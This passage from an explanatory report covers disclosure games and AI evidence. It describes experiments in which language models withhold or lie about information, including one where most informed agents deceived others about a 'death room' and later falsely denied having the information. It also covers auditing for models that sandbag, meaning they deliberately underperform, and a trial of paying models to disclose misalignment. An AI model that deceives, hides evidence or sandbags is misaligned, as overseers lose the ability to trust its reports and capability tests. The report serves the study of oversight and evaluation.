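Asking about several skills together may bring out more bad news. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders disclosed more unfavorable information when they had two facts to report instead of one. They expected receivers to be suspicious of a sender who revealed only one of the two. Receivers were no more skeptical than before, so the extra disclosure depended on a mistaken expectation that senders might lose with experience.

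Some people also hold back evidence to avoid misleading anyone. Most senders in the experiment by Farina and colleagues chose their most flattering evidence, as the theory predicts. But a minority did so only when the truth was favorable, and otherwise withheld flattering results that would have given the wrong impression. Their silence was informative, so forcing them to show something could have left receivers knowing less. An AI trained to be honest might also withhold misleading evidence, such as a lucky success.

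### Language models as senders and listeners

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, tested five language models in a game called MixTalk. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and writes a message about them. The receiver can check half of the facts, but only a few in each round, and then estimates all of them. The sender wants the receiver to overestimate some facts and to be accurate about others. Each claim slightly lowers the sender's payoff, each check lowers the receiver's, and the sender is penalized if a check exposes a lie.

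Every model played both roles against every model, including itself. *Omission* is the share of the facts that the sender left out, weighted by how much each fact mattered to the sender. *Pessimism* is the sum of how far below the average the receiver estimated each omitted fact, weighted by importance. A receiver that treats silence as bad news has a positive score, and one that ignores it scores zero. The payoffs are averages over both versions.

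| Model | Omission, 12 facts | Omission, 24 facts | Pessimism, 12 facts | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17% | 54% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 9% | 54% | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 77% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 60% | 0.03 | 0.46 | −0.09 |

With 12 facts, all five models were somewhat pessimistic about what the sender had left out. With 24 facts, senders left out at least half by weight, so total pessimism should have been greater, but it was −0.01 for Kimi, 0 for Gemini and −0.02 for GPT-4.1 mini. On average, these three treated omissions as uninformative, like the naive receivers in the number game.

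That was not necessarily a mistake. Since every claim had a cost, a sender might omit a fact because it was unimportant rather than bad. The right amount of pessimism depends on what the omitted facts were, but it should be lower than in a game where disclosure is free.

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are "largely inverse". Kimi tied for the best sender but was the second-worst receiver, while Gemini was the worst sender and nearly the best receiver. GPT-4.1 mini, the only model that does not reason before it answers, was weak in both roles. Five models are too few for a general rule, but a developer should not assume that a persuasive model will also be good at judging another model's evidence. The choice of receiver also mattered more than the choice of sender, since the best and worst receivers differed by 0.65 and the best and worst senders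 by only 0.07.

Another test by Mahmud and colleagues came closest to the original unraveling argument. Grok was the sender and GPT-5 mini was the receiver, which could see the true value of every fact that Grok disclosed. Grok then mostly stopped fabricating facts and left out unfavorable ones instead. When the researchers removed all the checks and the cost of making claims, fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. The receiver's estimates were most accurate when it could see the true values and least accurate when it had only claims it couldn't check.

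However, the receiver became more pessimistic about omitted facts as the evidence became *less* reliable. The unraveling argument implies the opposite, because silence is most informative when the sender could easily have proved something better. GPT-5 mini seems to have become generally suspicious when evidence was unreliable, without accounting for what the sender could have shown. This result comes from only one pair of models, neither among the strongest of late 2026, so a developer planning to use a newer model to interpret an AI's silences should run the same comparison on it first.

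Advice drawn from past games improved Grok's results as a receiver but did not help it interpret silence. The researchers told Grok how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim and how many checks they had used. In the 24-fact version, Grok's payoff rose by 6.5 percent, mainly because it spent less on checks.

### When listeners doubt a true warning

Listeners can also be too skeptical. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which AI agents can talk but cannot prove what they say. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three contain food and the fourth is a "death room". An agent scores 2 if it is alone in a food room, 1 if it shares the room with one other agent, 0 if it shares with more, and −1 in the death room. One agent knows which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone has this information.

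A true warning is hard to trust in this game, because an agent that wants a food room to itself could falsely call it the death room. The informed agent also has little reason to warn the others, since keeping them out of the death room leaves four agents competing for three food rooms.

Eight models each played the informed agent 49 times. They behaved deceptively in 73 percent of the runs, under a broad definition that includes keeping quiet. The rate was 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100 percent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The instructions told agents to maximize their scores and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret. The results therefore show that these models will withhold information strategically when a game rewards it, but not how often they would do so elsewhere.

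In the 79 runs where the informed agent was honest, 237 other agents received its warnings. About half of them expressed doubt, and 44 percent of these doubters entered the death room, compared with 21 percent of the rest. An agent choosing a room at random would have entered it 25 percent of the time, so the doubters did worse than if they had ignored the conversation.

Doubt may not have caused all of the difference. For example, an agent might have questioned a warning because it had already agreed to take that room. Casey and colleagues checked this and found only 15 agents who had already agreed to a room, and they were less likely than the others to express doubt. Other explanations remain possible, but the pattern is what one would expect if disbelief led to worse outcomes.

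When the researchers added one sentence telling all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, without saying who, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. For GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 90 percent of runs to none. The other agents also believed the warnings. At least one agent entered the death room in 88 percent of honest runs before the change, but in only one of 229 honest runs after it.

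Casey and colleagues suspect that the uninformed agents now pressed the others to say who knew. It was harder to hide information by staying silent, because every agent knew that someone had it. The second condition on the earlier list, that the developer knows the AI has evidence, works similarly. Some models responded by lying: the informed agent made false statements in 42 runs, compared with one before, nearly always by denying that it had the information. If the agents could have demanded proof, that would have prevented false warnings but not false denials.

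How a warning was worded also affected whether others believed it. The researchers made two more honest versions of an open-weight model, one by adjusting its internal activity and the other by training it. Both versions repeatedly warned the other agents. Among the listeners, 4 percent expressed doubt about the adjusted version's longer warnings, compared with 37 percent for the trained version's one-line warnings. Longer warnings are no harder to fake, so a developer should be careful not to believe an AI just because it explains itself at length.

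A developer might receive a warning of this kind if an AI says that it can bypass a safeguard but has no safe way to demonstrate it. Although the claim is cheap talk, it could justify a temporary restriction while the developer looks for a way to check it, even if the developer thinks it is probably false. With the losses used earlier for silent AIs, a restriction was worthwhile whenever the chance that the AI was strong exceeded one in eleven.

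### Hidden ability and offered deals

These games reward the sender for making a favorable impression or keeping a secret. For a permissions test, we need to know whether a model scores lower when a high score would bring restrictions. The Claude 3.7 transcript described earlier shows only that a model can consider doing this.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect AI models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones did. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved the other models.

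An improvement after training therefore does not prove that the model was hiding anything. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are sandbagging, and that training raises the scores of all 100 and of 180 of the other 900. Only about 36 percent of the 280 models that improve were sandbagging.

The developer can often set permissions using the score after training, without answering that question. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term way to remove possible sandbagging. If it reliably brought out everything a model could do, it would also let weak AIs prove that they are weak, which an ordinary permissions test does not.

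The first team created the underperformance on purpose, and a model that hides its ability without anyone having intended it might respond differently to training. The method also needs a correct demonstration of the task, which a developer may not have if no human can do the task or if the developer has never thought to test for the skill.

In May 2025, researchers ran a small test of paying models for disclosure. They offered models from several companies a share of $100 for evidence of their own misalignment and asked each how to spend its reward. Most models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, reported no misalignment. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported some in all five of its runs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in one, but mostly they described familiar flaws such as making up facts and producing biased text. The organizers paid them anyway, partly to build a record of keeping such promises.

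The trial provides little evidence about whether a deal could bring out a hidden capability. The organizers asked about misalignment, not ability, and the reports were mostly written descriptions, although the organizers also asked for example prompts they could try. The size of the reward depended on how compelling the evidence was, and Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out that this gave it a reason to make its flaws sound important. The models also answered in much the same way when told in a note that it was a test and nobody would be paid, so the money may have had little effect.

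The refusals are even harder to interpret, because nobody knows what those models could have revealed. Researchers could learn more by offering the deal to models like those Taylor and colleagues prepared, whose hidden abilities are already known to the researchers. They would reward only successful demonstrations, vary the size of the reward, and count how many models with hidden abilities stayed silent at each size.
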